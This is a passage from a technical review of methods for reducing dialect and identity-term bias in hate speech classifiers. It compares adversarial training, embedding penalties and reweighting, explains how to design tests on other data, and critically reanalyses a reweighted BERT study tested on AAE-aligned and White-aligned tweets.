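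| Training | Accuracy | False positives, held-out AAE-aligned tweets | False positives, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, ordinary | 81.2% | 20.9% | 16.4% |
| Founta, adversarial | 80.3% | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| Davidson, ordinary | 91.9% | 38.3% | 23.7% |
| Davidson, adversarial | 90.7% | 42.6% | 24.3% |

The method modestly reduced false positives on Founta but failed on Davidson. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97% of the AAE-aligned test tweets in Davidson as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. The small number of harmless tweets does not explain why the much larger outside sample showed no improvement either. If the training labels were equally one-sided, dialect and label almost coincided, so the encoder could hardly hide one without hiding the other.

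Even on Founta, much of the dialect probably remained detectable. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points on either collection, and longer training sharply reduced the hate speech classifier's accuracy.

### Penalising a direction in the embedding

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalise only the part of the representation that varies with the cue. Their method, SCER, takes the network's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that enter its final layer, and averages them for each group. In toxicity data, the difference between the average for harmless comments that mention an identity and the average for harmless comments that do not should mainly reflect the identity. Averaging this difference with the same difference for toxic comments gives a spurious direction. The difference between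 the averages for toxic and harmless comments, when both groups mention an identity or neither does, gives a core direction.

SCER then measures how closely the final layer's weights align with each direction and multiplies the alignment by the size of the difference. The result is $s$ for the spurious direction and $c$ for the core direction. Training minimises the Group DRO loss plus $\lambda_1 s - \lambda_2 c$, where the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each term.

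The justification comes from a simplified model in which every group's embeddings follow a bell curve of the same shape and the cue almost always agrees with the label. The worst group's error is then usually $\Phi\big(\tfrac{s-c}{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $c=3$, reducing $s$ from 1 to 0 lowers this error from 16% to 7%.

The method needs group labels for the training data, or another method to infer them. Park and colleagues report accuracy for each group but do not report false positives. On CivilComments, the method's average accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with ordinary training, almost exactly the same drop as with Group DRO alone.

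### Penalties compared with weights

If every training text with "gay" is hateful, no set of positive weights can break the link between the word and the label, but Kennedy and colleagues' penalty can still reduce the word's importance. There is some evidence from SCER that penalties help when counterexamples are missing. Park and colleagues trained models on red and green handwritten digits, with colour as the cue, and left out one of the four combinations of class and colour. Worst-group accuracy was 44.1% with Group DRO and 59.6% with SCER. However, colour still varied within the other class, and SCER needed that variation to estimate a spurious direction.

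A penalty may remove real evidence. Joshi, Pan and He used a related technique that deletes a cue from a network's representations. Deleting the irrelevant "!!" did little harm, but deleting word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on inference pairs that have high overlap but whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, because the network needs to combine overlap with other evidence. Balancing the data left the cue in place, and a simple classifier could detect overlap from the network's representations with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before balancing. Identity terms pose the same problem, since whether a post is hate speech often depends on whom it is about.

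The two approaches have performed about equally well on dialect. In Han and colleagues' sentiment task, adversarial training gave an accuracy of 74.3% and a gap of 22.2 between AAE-aligned and White-aligned tweets, almost the same results as balancing the data. Compared with ordinary training, though, adversarial training took 36 times as long, while balancing took slightly less time. Attanasio and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' weights, but on two of their three sets of artificial sentences the scores match those of a classifier that flags everything, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of weighting.

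Developers can combine weights with a penalty if they have some counterexamples, because weights multiply the ordinary loss and a penalty is a separate term. The penalty also remains in the loss after the network has fitted the training examples, when weights lose their effect. SCER, for example, adds a penalty to Group DRO, which raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8% on coloured digits where colour agreed with the class 95% of the time. It matters which part of training the weights affect. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, weighting only the adversary's examples did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in any setting, possibly because the main classifier was still learning from unbalanced data.

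## How to design a test on other data, and what it can show

An in-domain test set contains the same cues as the training data, so a remedy that works can lower the score. Suppose that 100 test comments contain the word "gay" and 80 of them are toxic. A classifier that flags every comment with the word gets 80 right. Another classifier ignores the word and judges the rest of the comment, with 75% accuracy on both toxic and harmless comments, so it gets 75 right. On a website where only 20 of the 100 comments are toxic, the first classifier would get 20 right and the second would still get 75.

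Schuster and colleagues' weights had this effect, lowering accuracy on FEVER's development set while raising it on the symmetric pairs. But in-domain accuracy also falls when a remedy damages a classifier, so distinguishing reduced bias from damage requires another kind of test.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rates in two populations | Unlabelled texts from each | Whether the classifier flags one population more often |
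| Another labelled corpus | Labels with roughly the same meaning | Whether accuracy carries over |
| Challenge set | A cue chosen in advance, and texts built around it | Whether the classifier relies on that cue |
| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels for the test data | Whether the classifier fails on a listed group |

### Comparing flag rates in two populations

A flag rate is the share of a set of texts that a classifier assigns to an abusive class, rightly or wrongly. Measuring it requires no labels, so researchers can use millions of texts. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared flag rates for AAE-aligned and White-aligned tweets.

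They trained a separate classifier on each of five Twitter collections. Waseem and Hovy labelled the 16,849 tweets in the first collection themselves, and feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the 6,909 in the second for Waseem. The third was the 24,783 Davidson tweets, and the fourth was 91,951 of Founta's. The fifth contained 20,360 tweets that Golbeck and colleagues found using ten keywords and phrases and labelled as harassment or not.

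The classifiers used logistic regression on runs of up to three words. The researchers avoided pretrained word representations because these might have added their own bias. The disparities should therefore come mainly from the data. They ran each classifier on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each population and averaged the results.

| Training tweets | Class | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Difference (points) | Ratio |
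|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Founta | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 9.8 | 2.2 |

AAE-aligned tweets had the higher flag rate for every class in the table except racism, which the classifier almost never predicted. The classifier trained on activists' labels still flagged AAE-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often.

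Two words explain some of the difference. A form of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. For "bitch" the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets put nearly every tweet with either word into one of its two abusive classes. Overall, it put 22.2% of AAE-aligned tweets and 8.4% of White-aligned ones into those classes, a difference of 13.8 points. The two words can account for at most about 3.5 of those points.

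Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most disparities shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 57.8% of AAE-aligned tweets and 64.5% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 7.4% of AAE-aligned tweets and 2.7% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech. The ratio between those two rates is larger than it is for tweets in general.

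### Inferring dialect from where people live

The dialect estimates came from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They proceeded as follows.

1. They collected 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States had sent in 2013 with location data. They matched each tweet to a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents.
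2. For each user, they averaged the shares of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian residents over the places the user had tweeted from.
3. They fitted a model with four categories of language, one for each population. The model learns how common every word is in each category and estimates how much of each tweet belongs to each.

The model assigns each word in a tweet to a category, favouring categories in which that word is common. It also favours those that fit the user's neighbourhoods and the rest of the tweet, through the factor

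$$\frac{N_k + 10\,\pi_k}{N + 10}$$

Here $N$ is the number of other words in the tweet, $N_k$ is how many of them are currently in category $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the user's average census share for that population. The neighbourhood counts as much as ten words. If a user's neighbourhoods are 30% black and eight of ten other words are in the black category, the factor for that category is (8 + 3)/20, or 0.55, so the wording can outweigh the location.

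Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% in the black or the white category and at most 10% in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. This left 1.1 million AAE-aligned and 14.5 million White-aligned tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the black category against known features of the dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in that category as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in their AAE-aligned tweets as in their White-aligned ones.

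The method still misclassifies individual people. Census figures describe a neighbourhood rather than an author, and Blodgett and colleagues call them only a "rough proxy". Not all African Americans use the dialect, and the 80% threshold also excludes many people who switch between dialects.

Random errors of this kind make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true flag rates are 10% and 5%, but 20% of the texts in each set belong in the other. The measured rates will be 9% and 6%, and the ratio will fall from 2 to 1.5. Errors related to the wording can make the disparity look larger. The spellings that the model links to the black category include "bxtch" and "axx", so the model partly selects tweets by words that also affect an abuse classifier's output.

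### Rates, differences, ratios and errors

Suppose an ordinary classifier flags 10% of AAE-aligned tweets and 5% of White-aligned ones, and researchers try two remedies.

| | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Remedy A | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 2.0 |
| Remedy B | 8% | 3% | 5 points | 2.7 |

Researchers who reported only the difference between the flagging rates would conclude that remedy A removed 60% of the disparity, while those who reported only the ratio would conclude that it removed none. With remedy A, the classifier flags 60 fewer of every 1,000 AAE-aligned tweets, but an AAE-aligned tweet is still twice as likely to be flagged as a White-aligned one. Raising the threshold for flagging could produce the same figures, but the classifier would then miss more abuse. Remedy B reduces both rates but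 increases the ratio.

Unequal flag rates also need not mean unequal error rates, because a classifier with the same error rates everywhere still flags more texts where abuse is more common. If a share $r$ of the texts is truly abusive, the classifier catches a share $T$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $E$ of the harmless ones, the flag rate is

$$F = rT + (1-r)E$$

If two populations have the same true rate of abuse but the classifier flags one more often, it catches more of that population's abuse, wrongly flags more of its harmless texts, or both.

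Davidson and colleagues had no labels for abuse in their dialect tweets and acknowledge that different rates of abuse could explain their results. But since $T$ cannot exceed 1, the formula implies that $E$ is at least $(F-r)/(1-r)$. Founta and colleagues estimated that up to 3% of tweets in general are abusive. If that limit holds for AAE-aligned tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson data, which flags 22.2% of them, wrongly flags at least 19.8% of the harmless ones. If it also holds for White-aligned tweets, the classifier wrongly flags at most 8.7% of the harmless ones.

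That would show a real difference in errors, but the assumption may be too strict, because the "offensive" class covers more than abuse. The Golbeck classifier's flag rates are 3.2% and 2.3%, so the calculation can't show whether its errors differ.

Researchers should report the flag rate for each population, the difference and ratio between the two rates, and the errors on a labelled sample. Labelling a few hundred flagged tweets from each population is enough to estimate false alarms. If 270 of 300 flagged tweets are harmless and the flag rate is 10%, false alarms make up about 9% of all tweets in that population. Estimating missed abuse takes far more labelling, because if 1% of unflagged tweets were abusive, a sample of 300 would contain only about three abusive tweets. Labellers should know the dialect, because Sap and colleagues found that information about dialect changed what workers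 considered offensive.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

A second labelled corpus lets researchers measure a classifier's error rates directly. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT on each of four Twitter collections and tested every classifier on all four. One collection was OLID, which has 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language. To make the collections comparable, they reduced all labels to abusive and not abusive. The table gives macro F1.

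| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 87.6% | 53.0% | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| Davidson | 69.3% | 93.5% | 91.6% | 68.5% |
| Founta | 60.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 74.5% |
| OLID | 62.7% | 73.1% | 91.6% | 77.4% |

The fairest comparisons are within a column, where the test tweets are the same. The classifier trained on OLID scored 14 points higher on Founta's tweets than on OLID's, but only because Founta's are easier to classify. On Founta's tweets, it scored 1.8 points lower than the classifier trained on Founta's data.

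The classifier trained on the Waseem tweets did much worse on other datasets. Its accuracy on the Davidson tweets was 56.3%, while flagging every tweet would have given 77.4%. Twitter had removed many of the original Waseem tweets, leaving 17 racist ones, so its training data contained little abuse other than sexism. Founta's tweets and OLID had more in common with each other. The search terms used to collect OLID also matched about 6,600 of Founta's tweets.

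Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive texts produce classifiers that generalise better. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, found the evidence mixed, since other researchers got their best results with the datasets that had the least abuse. This matters for reweighting because many schemes also change the balance of labels, so a gain on another corpus could come from that change rather than from weaker reliance on a cue.

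Yin and Zubiaga also review a comparison by Fortuna and colleagues (2021), who could not confirm an effect of label proportions. BERT and its variant ALBERT tended to generalise best, although simpler models sometimes beat them. Broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" generalised better than "hate speech", probably because people disagree more about what counts as hate.

### Wording, topic and definition

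A classifier can fail on another corpus because the abuse uses different words or concerns different topics, or because the annotators used a different definition of abuse. Reweighting might reduce the classifier's dependence on the words and topics in its training data, but it cannot make the classifier apply a new definition.

*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* tests the effect of changing only the topic. The researchers divided one dataset equally among five topics, then trained classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The paper reports that these classifiers achieved, on average, 96% of the performance of training on the target topic in English and 92% in Turkish. Tweets about gender and religion were the most useful training data for other topics, and tweets about sports were the least useful. The losses from changing topic are much smaller than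 most of those in the four-corpus comparison, which suggests that a change of topic alone does not explain the worst failures.

Differences in how datasets define offensive language probably contribute to a classifier's errors on other data. When Swamy and colleagues ran their OLID classifier on the Waseem tweets labelled sexist, it classified 57% of them as not offensive. It may have missed some because their wording only implies sexism, while others may fall outside what OLID's annotators considered offensive. Similarly, *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) found that a classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments recognised 94% of Founta's abusive tweets, but that the Wikipedia data were poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist ones.

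If the training and test corpora's definitions of a label disagree about 15% of the test texts, a classifier that has learned the training definition perfectly will reach only 85% accuracy on the test corpus. Researchers can estimate this maximum accuracy by relabelling a few hundred test texts under the training corpus's guidelines. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference in labelling for reliance on a spurious cue.

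Even when two datasets define hate speech the same way, differences in wording remain a problem. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) points out that a classifier that relies on particular slurs or mentions of minorities may miss hate expressed differently on another platform.

### Testing in other languages

Testing in a new language changes nearly all the words, but it usually changes the dataset too. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate these two effects. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID and tested it on MLMA, a hate speech collection in English, French and Arabic. The drop in performance on MLMA's English texts measures the effect of the new dataset, and any further drop in French or Arabic measures the effect of language. They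 found that the dataset effect was much larger.

This subtraction assumes that the dataset effect is the same in all three languages. But inoffensive texts made up 11.8% of the English test set and 27.3% of the Arabic one, and macro F1 depends on that balance. A classifier that caught 60% of offensive texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would score about 54% on the English set and 64% on the Arabic one. That ten-point difference could hide a loss from the change of language. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more than the distance between languages.

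Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, reached a different conclusion using 14 languages. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on one language at a time and tested it on all 14. Most training sets contained equal numbers of hateful and other texts, so class balance was less likely to affect the results.

| Trained on → tested on | Macro F1 | Trained and tested on the target language |
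|---|---|---|
| Urdu → Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Indonesian → Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English → French | 78 | 94 |
| English → German | 69 | 90 |
| Bengali → German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese → Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Across all language pairs, the score had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the similarity of the two languages, 0.35 with the overlap in the periods when the texts were collected, and −0.19 with the difference in the amount of hateful training data. Language similarity therefore leaves most of the variation in the score unexplained. The ability to detect explicit slurs and threats transferred even between distant languages, but the ability to detect sarcasm and historical allusions often did not.

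Each language had only one dataset, so Bokaei and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of language from those of topic, platform or annotation. The English, French, Spanish and German data all came from the same earlier publication, which may be one reason they transferred well to one another.

Very low scores should also be compared with a trivial classifier's score. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports that BERT fine-tuned on English data averaged a macro F1 of 86.6% on English test sets but 45.2% on a Vietnamese one. Since 18% of the Vietnamese texts were hateful, a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 45%.

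### Challenge sets

A challenge set contains texts for which a known cue no longer predicts the label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one called HANS, which tests for three shortcuts in natural language inference. In each, the classifier labels a hypothesis as following from the premise because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise.

| Repeated part | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
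|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| A complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. To keep unfamiliar words from causing errors, they used plausible combinations of nouns and verbs and chose verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI.

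Few training examples in MultiNLI would teach a network to avoid the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a network could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

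BERT and three older networks scored well on ordinary MultiNLI data. On HANS, their accuracy was almost perfect when the shortcut gave the right answer but mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. A network that used grammatical trees did better than the other older networks on unbroken runs of words, so a network's design affects how much it relies on the shortcut. But McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data, because other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects.

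This pattern is strong evidence that the model relies on a particular cue. Neither flag rates nor another corpus can provide such evidence. But a good score is evidence only about the cues in the set. It may also come from a new shortcut, such as rejecting every hypothesis that repeats the premise, so researchers should report the two halves separately. If they add similar sentences to the training data, they can no longer use the set to test transfer to unfamiliar examples.

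### Worst-group accuracy

A benchmark with group labels lets researchers test on real texts without writing new ones. Worst-group accuracy is calculated with counterexamples scored separately, so a remedy can improve it while lowering average accuracy. But the texts usually come from the same collection as the training data, with the same topics and annotators. If those annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, a classifier has to repeat their mistakes to score well. The result also covers only the labeled groups, and CivilComments, for example, has no dialect groups.

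Chance affects the lowest score more than the average. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 70% on each of 16 groups, and each group has 150 test comments. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the lowest of the 16 will be about 63.5% on average. Researchers therefore need large groups, or at least an estimate of this uncertainty, before they treat a change of a few points in the lowest score as an improvement.

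### Controls

Every comparison needs several training runs from different random starting points, because networks with similar in-domain scores can differ widely on other data. Earlier studies reported scores of 12.9% and 26.7% for BERT with ordinary training on the half of HANS where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A single reweighted run that scored 27% would be weak evidence that the weights helped. Bokaei and colleagues used five runs for each setting.

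Researchers should also choose the strength of the weights, the length of training and the threshold without using the target data. Yin and Zubiaga describe a classifier that once had the best results on the Waseem tweets, partly because its developers extracted features from the training and test tweets together. On another collection, its F1 was about 30 points lower. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, training on one dataset and testing on others without adaptation. It reserves two datasets for testing only, including HateCheck, a challenge set for hate speech.

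Testing a remedy on one target dataset is not enough, because the remedy may happen to suit that dataset. Sarwar and Murdock (2021) make this criticism in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, discussing work by Arango and colleagues, who had improved the results of a classifier trained on the Waseem dataset when it was tested on another collection. Arango and colleagues had both limited the influence of prolific authors and added tweets from a different source, so Sarwar and Murdock could not tell which change had helped.

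To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers should compare the reweighted classifier with an unweighted one that has the same network, data and number of training passes. When comparing flag rates, they should also adjust the unweighted classifier's threshold until both classifiers flag the same share of texts overall. If the disparity is then equal, the weights have reduced it no more than a stricter threshold would. As a further control, they can shuffle the weights among training examples with the same label, which preserves the label balance and the spread of the weights but breaks their connection to the cues. Dixon and colleagues used random passages in a similar way, to control for the amount of extra data.

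## A reweighted hate speech classifier tested on two dialects

In 2020, Mozafari and colleagues took the phrase-based weights that Schuster and colleagues had designed for fact-checking and applied them to hate speech detection. They hoped to reduce both data-driven and algorithm-driven bias. They trained classifiers with and without the weights, then compared them on AAE-aligned and White-aligned tweets.

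### From training tweets to the dialect test

They used the Waseem and Davidson tweets separately and proceeded as follows.

1. They converted the tweets to lower case, removed user names, links, emoticons and punctuation, and put 80% of each collection into a training set, 10% into a validation set and 10% into a test set.
2. They ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information to see which ones went with each label. In the Waseem tweets, phrases about Islam and Muslims went with racism, and phrases containing "women", "feminism" or "sexist" went with sexism. In the Davidson tweets, slurs went with hate and words such as "bitch" with offensive language.
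3. They computed a weight for every training and validation tweet, using Schuster and colleagues' objective and all two-word phrases, not only the top-ranked ones.
4. They fine-tuned BERT on each collection, with the ordinary loss and with the weighted loss.
5. They ran the resulting classifiers on 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 White-aligned tweets and averaged the probability of each class over each population.

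They tried four designs for the layers on top of BERT. A convolutional network that combined the outputs of all twelve BERT layers scored best in-domain. For the dialect test, they reported results only for the plain output layer, because it did best on that test. Because they used the target data to make that choice, the results may look better than they should.

### Rates before and after weighting

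The ratios in the table come from unrounded rates.

| Training tweets | Class | Weights | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | racism | no | 4.9% | 0.5% | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| | | yes | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| | sexism | no | 16.2% | 5.5% | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| | | yes | 23.5% | 9.2% | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | hate | no | 5.8% | 2.6% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
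| | | yes | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| | offensive | no | 36.0% | 14.3% | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| | | yes | 19.3% | 10.6% | 8.7 | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, and Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the weights significantly reduced racial bias. The results for the offensive class support this conclusion best. The proportion of AAE-aligned tweets classified as offensive fell by almost half, and the difference in that proportion between the two populations fell by more than half.

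The racism result is weaker than the paper's description of it. The ratio fell from 10.6 to 3.7, a decrease of 65%. The paper's figure of a decrease "by 6.8 times" is roughly the difference between those two ratios. Part of the decrease came from a higher rate for White-aligned tweets. If that rate had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen only to about 6.

The difference between the populations grew for sexism. Mozafari and colleagues write that weighting made the classifier less likely to label AAE-aligned tweets as sexist, but their table shows a rise from 16.2% to 23.5%. This rise outweighs the improvement on racism, so the combined rate for the two abusive classes went from 21.1% to 26.3% for AAE-aligned tweets and from 6.0% to 9.9% for White-aligned ones. People who write in AAE would have been worse off with the weighted Waseem classifier, despite its better ratios.

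### A shift in the labels or a weaker cue

The rise may have occurred because the objective also treats an uneven balance of labels as a bias. Because 68% of the Waseem tweets are neither racist nor sexist, a phrase unrelated to abuse will usually appear in harmless tweets. The objective pushes each phrase towards an equal split between the three labels, which gives racist and sexist tweets more influence. In the Davidson tweets, the most common label is "offensive", at 77%, so the same objective gives the other two labels more influence. This explanation fits the results, in which the sexism rate rose and the offensive rate fell in both populations.

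Changing the label balance works much like changing the threshold for flagging. A simple model can help distinguish that effect from a weaker reaction to dialect. Suppose the classifier's scores for a class follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups of tweets, and it flags every tweet above some threshold. Given the unweighted sexism rates of 16.2% and 5.5%, the average AAE-aligned tweet would then score 0.61 standard deviations above the average White-aligned one. The weighted rates, 23.5% and 9.2%, also give 0.61. In this model, lowering the threshold alone would have raised both rates by the same amounts as reweighting did, and so lowered the ratio between them.

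For the other classes, the distance between the two groups shrank. It fell from 0.71 to 0.38 standard deviations for offensive language, from 0.37 to 0.15 for hate, and from about 0.9 to 0.5 for racism. For offensive language, a stricter threshold that cut the AAE-aligned rate to 19.3% would have cut the White-aligned rate to about 6%, but with the weights it was 10.6%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the weights did more than change how often the classifiers predicted each label. Shuffling the weights among tweets with the same label would have tested this directly.

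### The loss on the original collections

In-domain F1 fell from 81% to 78% on the Waseem tweets and from 91% to 86% on the Davidson tweets. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop to the phrases that the training and test tweets share, but the scores could also have fallen because reweighting damaged the classifier.

The low score on hate, the rarest class, is also not visible in the reported scores. Mozafari and colleagues call their measure macro F1, which is the plain average across classes, but their scores for the convolutional version match an average weighted by the number of tweets in each class. The counts they published for the Davidson tweets give an F1 of 39% for hate, 96% for offensive and 92% for neither. The plain average of these is 75%, and the weighted average is 92%, which is the score they reported. For the Waseem tweets, the plain average is 82%, while the weighted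 average and the reported score are both 88%.

If the other scores were calculated in the same way, the fall from 91% to 86% comes mostly from errors on offensive and harmless tweets. Hate speech makes up less than 6% of the collection, and the convolutional version already classified 90 of 142 hateful test tweets as merely offensive, so even a classifier that stopped recognising hate speech altogether would lose only about two points.

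### What the averages and t values can support

The rates in the dialect test are averages of predicted probabilities, although Mozafari and colleagues describe them as the share of tweets assigned to each class. A classifier that gave every tweet a 10% chance of being hateful would have an average of 10% but flag nothing. Weighting may therefore have made the classifiers less confident without changing many of their decisions.

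The significance tests contain an error. For hate after weighting, the table lists a t value of 1.815 and a p value below 0.001. The t value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. In samples this large, a t value of 1.815 corresponds to a p value of about 0.07. The preprint by Mozafari and colleagues lists the same numbers, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce the mistake.

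The t value is also impossible for the sample they describe. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if their mean is $m$, their variance is at most $m(1-m)$. With 10,000 tweets in each population, t must therefore be at least about

$$\frac{0.043-0.031}{\sqrt{(0.043\times0.957+0.031\times0.969)/10{,}000}} \approx 4.5$$

Five of the eight t values in the table are too small by this calculation. All eight would be possible with 1,000 tweets in each population. In that case, the remaining gap for hate could be due to chance in the choice of tweets, and that would favour the weights. With 10,000 tweets, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Neither version of the test accounts for variation between training runs, and the table gives only one result for each classifier.

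These tweets also have no labels for abuse, but we can again roughly estimate the errors from Founta and colleagues' upper estimate that 3% of tweets are abusive. If that holds for AAE-aligned tweets, the unweighted Davidson classifier gave the harmless ones an average probability of 40% to 43% for the two abusive classes combined. Weighting would have lowered that average to between 21% and 24%, a large reduction. These figures don't show how much real abuse the weighted classifier missed.

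A much simpler word-counting model, which Davidson and colleagues had trained on the same collection without weights, put 22.2% of AAE-aligned tweets in the two abusive classes, close to the weighted BERT's average of 23.6%. It put 8.4% of White-aligned tweets in those classes, compared with 13.7% for the weighted BERT, so the ratio between its two rates was worse.

### Does the bias lie in the model?

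Mozafari and colleagues were surprised by the tenfold ratio for racism and inferred that the bias came from the trained model rather than the dataset. Most of the racist tweets in the Waseem collection attack Muslims. The AAE-aligned tweets that the classifier labelled racist mostly contained words such as "bitch" and the variant of the n-word ending in "-a". The researchers suggest that BERT learned during pretraining to associate such words with race.

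Some evidence supports this. Davidson and colleagues found the two spellings of the n-word in only 4 and 10 of the tweets in the two overlapping Waseem sets, and their classifiers, which had no pretraining, gave racism ratios of 0.5 and 1.0. But their classifiers differ from BERT in overall design as well as pretraining, and Mozafari and colleagues trained on the two sets merged. Data and pretraining may also have worked together. BERT could have learned from Wikipedia and books that a slur concerns race, and from the Waseem tweets that posts about a race or religion are usually racist.

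Isolating the effect of pretraining requires training the same network on the same tweets several times, starting from random parameters each time. If the high ratio disappeared, pretraining would be the likely cause. A second comparison should keep BERT and change the tweets. If the ratio changed then, the dataset would be part of the cause too.

Okpala, Cheng and colleagues made a version of the second comparison in *AAEBERT*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of the two Waseem sets separately, then averaged the predicted probabilities over 999 tweets from each population. BERTweet was pretrained on tweets, and HateBERT on comments from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the racism ratios without debiasing.

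| Pretrained model | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Waseem's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.97 | 4.07 |
| BERTweet | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| HateBERT | 1.20 | 3.71 |

BERT had almost no disparity after training on one set and a fourfold disparity after training on the other, so the training tweets contribute to the bias. The differences within the second column suggest that pretraining matters as well. But all of these averages are below 2%, so a handful of tweets could change the ratios considerably.

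Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran the first comparison on other data. They trained RoBERTa on toxic Wikipedia comments, with and without pretraining, and measured how its errors differed between identity terms. The pattern of bias was similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.64. Pretraining raised the median bias slightly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", were no smaller without it. Accuracy was 94.3% with pretraining and only 67.4% without it, so the two versions differed in much more than their prior associations.

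A statistical analysis of the same experiments linked false positives to the fine-tuning data. When toxic comments made up 10% more of the mentions of an identity in that data, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher. The rate was 3.7% higher when the pretrained model's negative associations with the identity were one standard deviation stronger.

Steed and colleagues also found a reason to doubt reweighting. They balanced the pronouns within each occupation in online biographies, and the pretrained network's biases before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. They also report that the biases remained fairly stable, which the correlation alone doesn't establish, since it would still be high if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion. Han and colleagues, by contrast, had narrowed the gender gap on biographies by dropping examples.

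Testing more models would make such conclusions more reliable. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) compared more than a dozen fine-tuned models on two toxicity datasets and found that fairness depended on the combination of model, task and dataset, with no general relation to model size. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) varied the pretraining text across twelve models, then fine-tuned them all on one toxicity task. Before fine-tuning, models pretrained on web text completed sentences about people with words such as "stupid" and "insane", while those pretrained on Wikipedia tended to use milder words such as "wrong" and "injured".

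### The bias that remained

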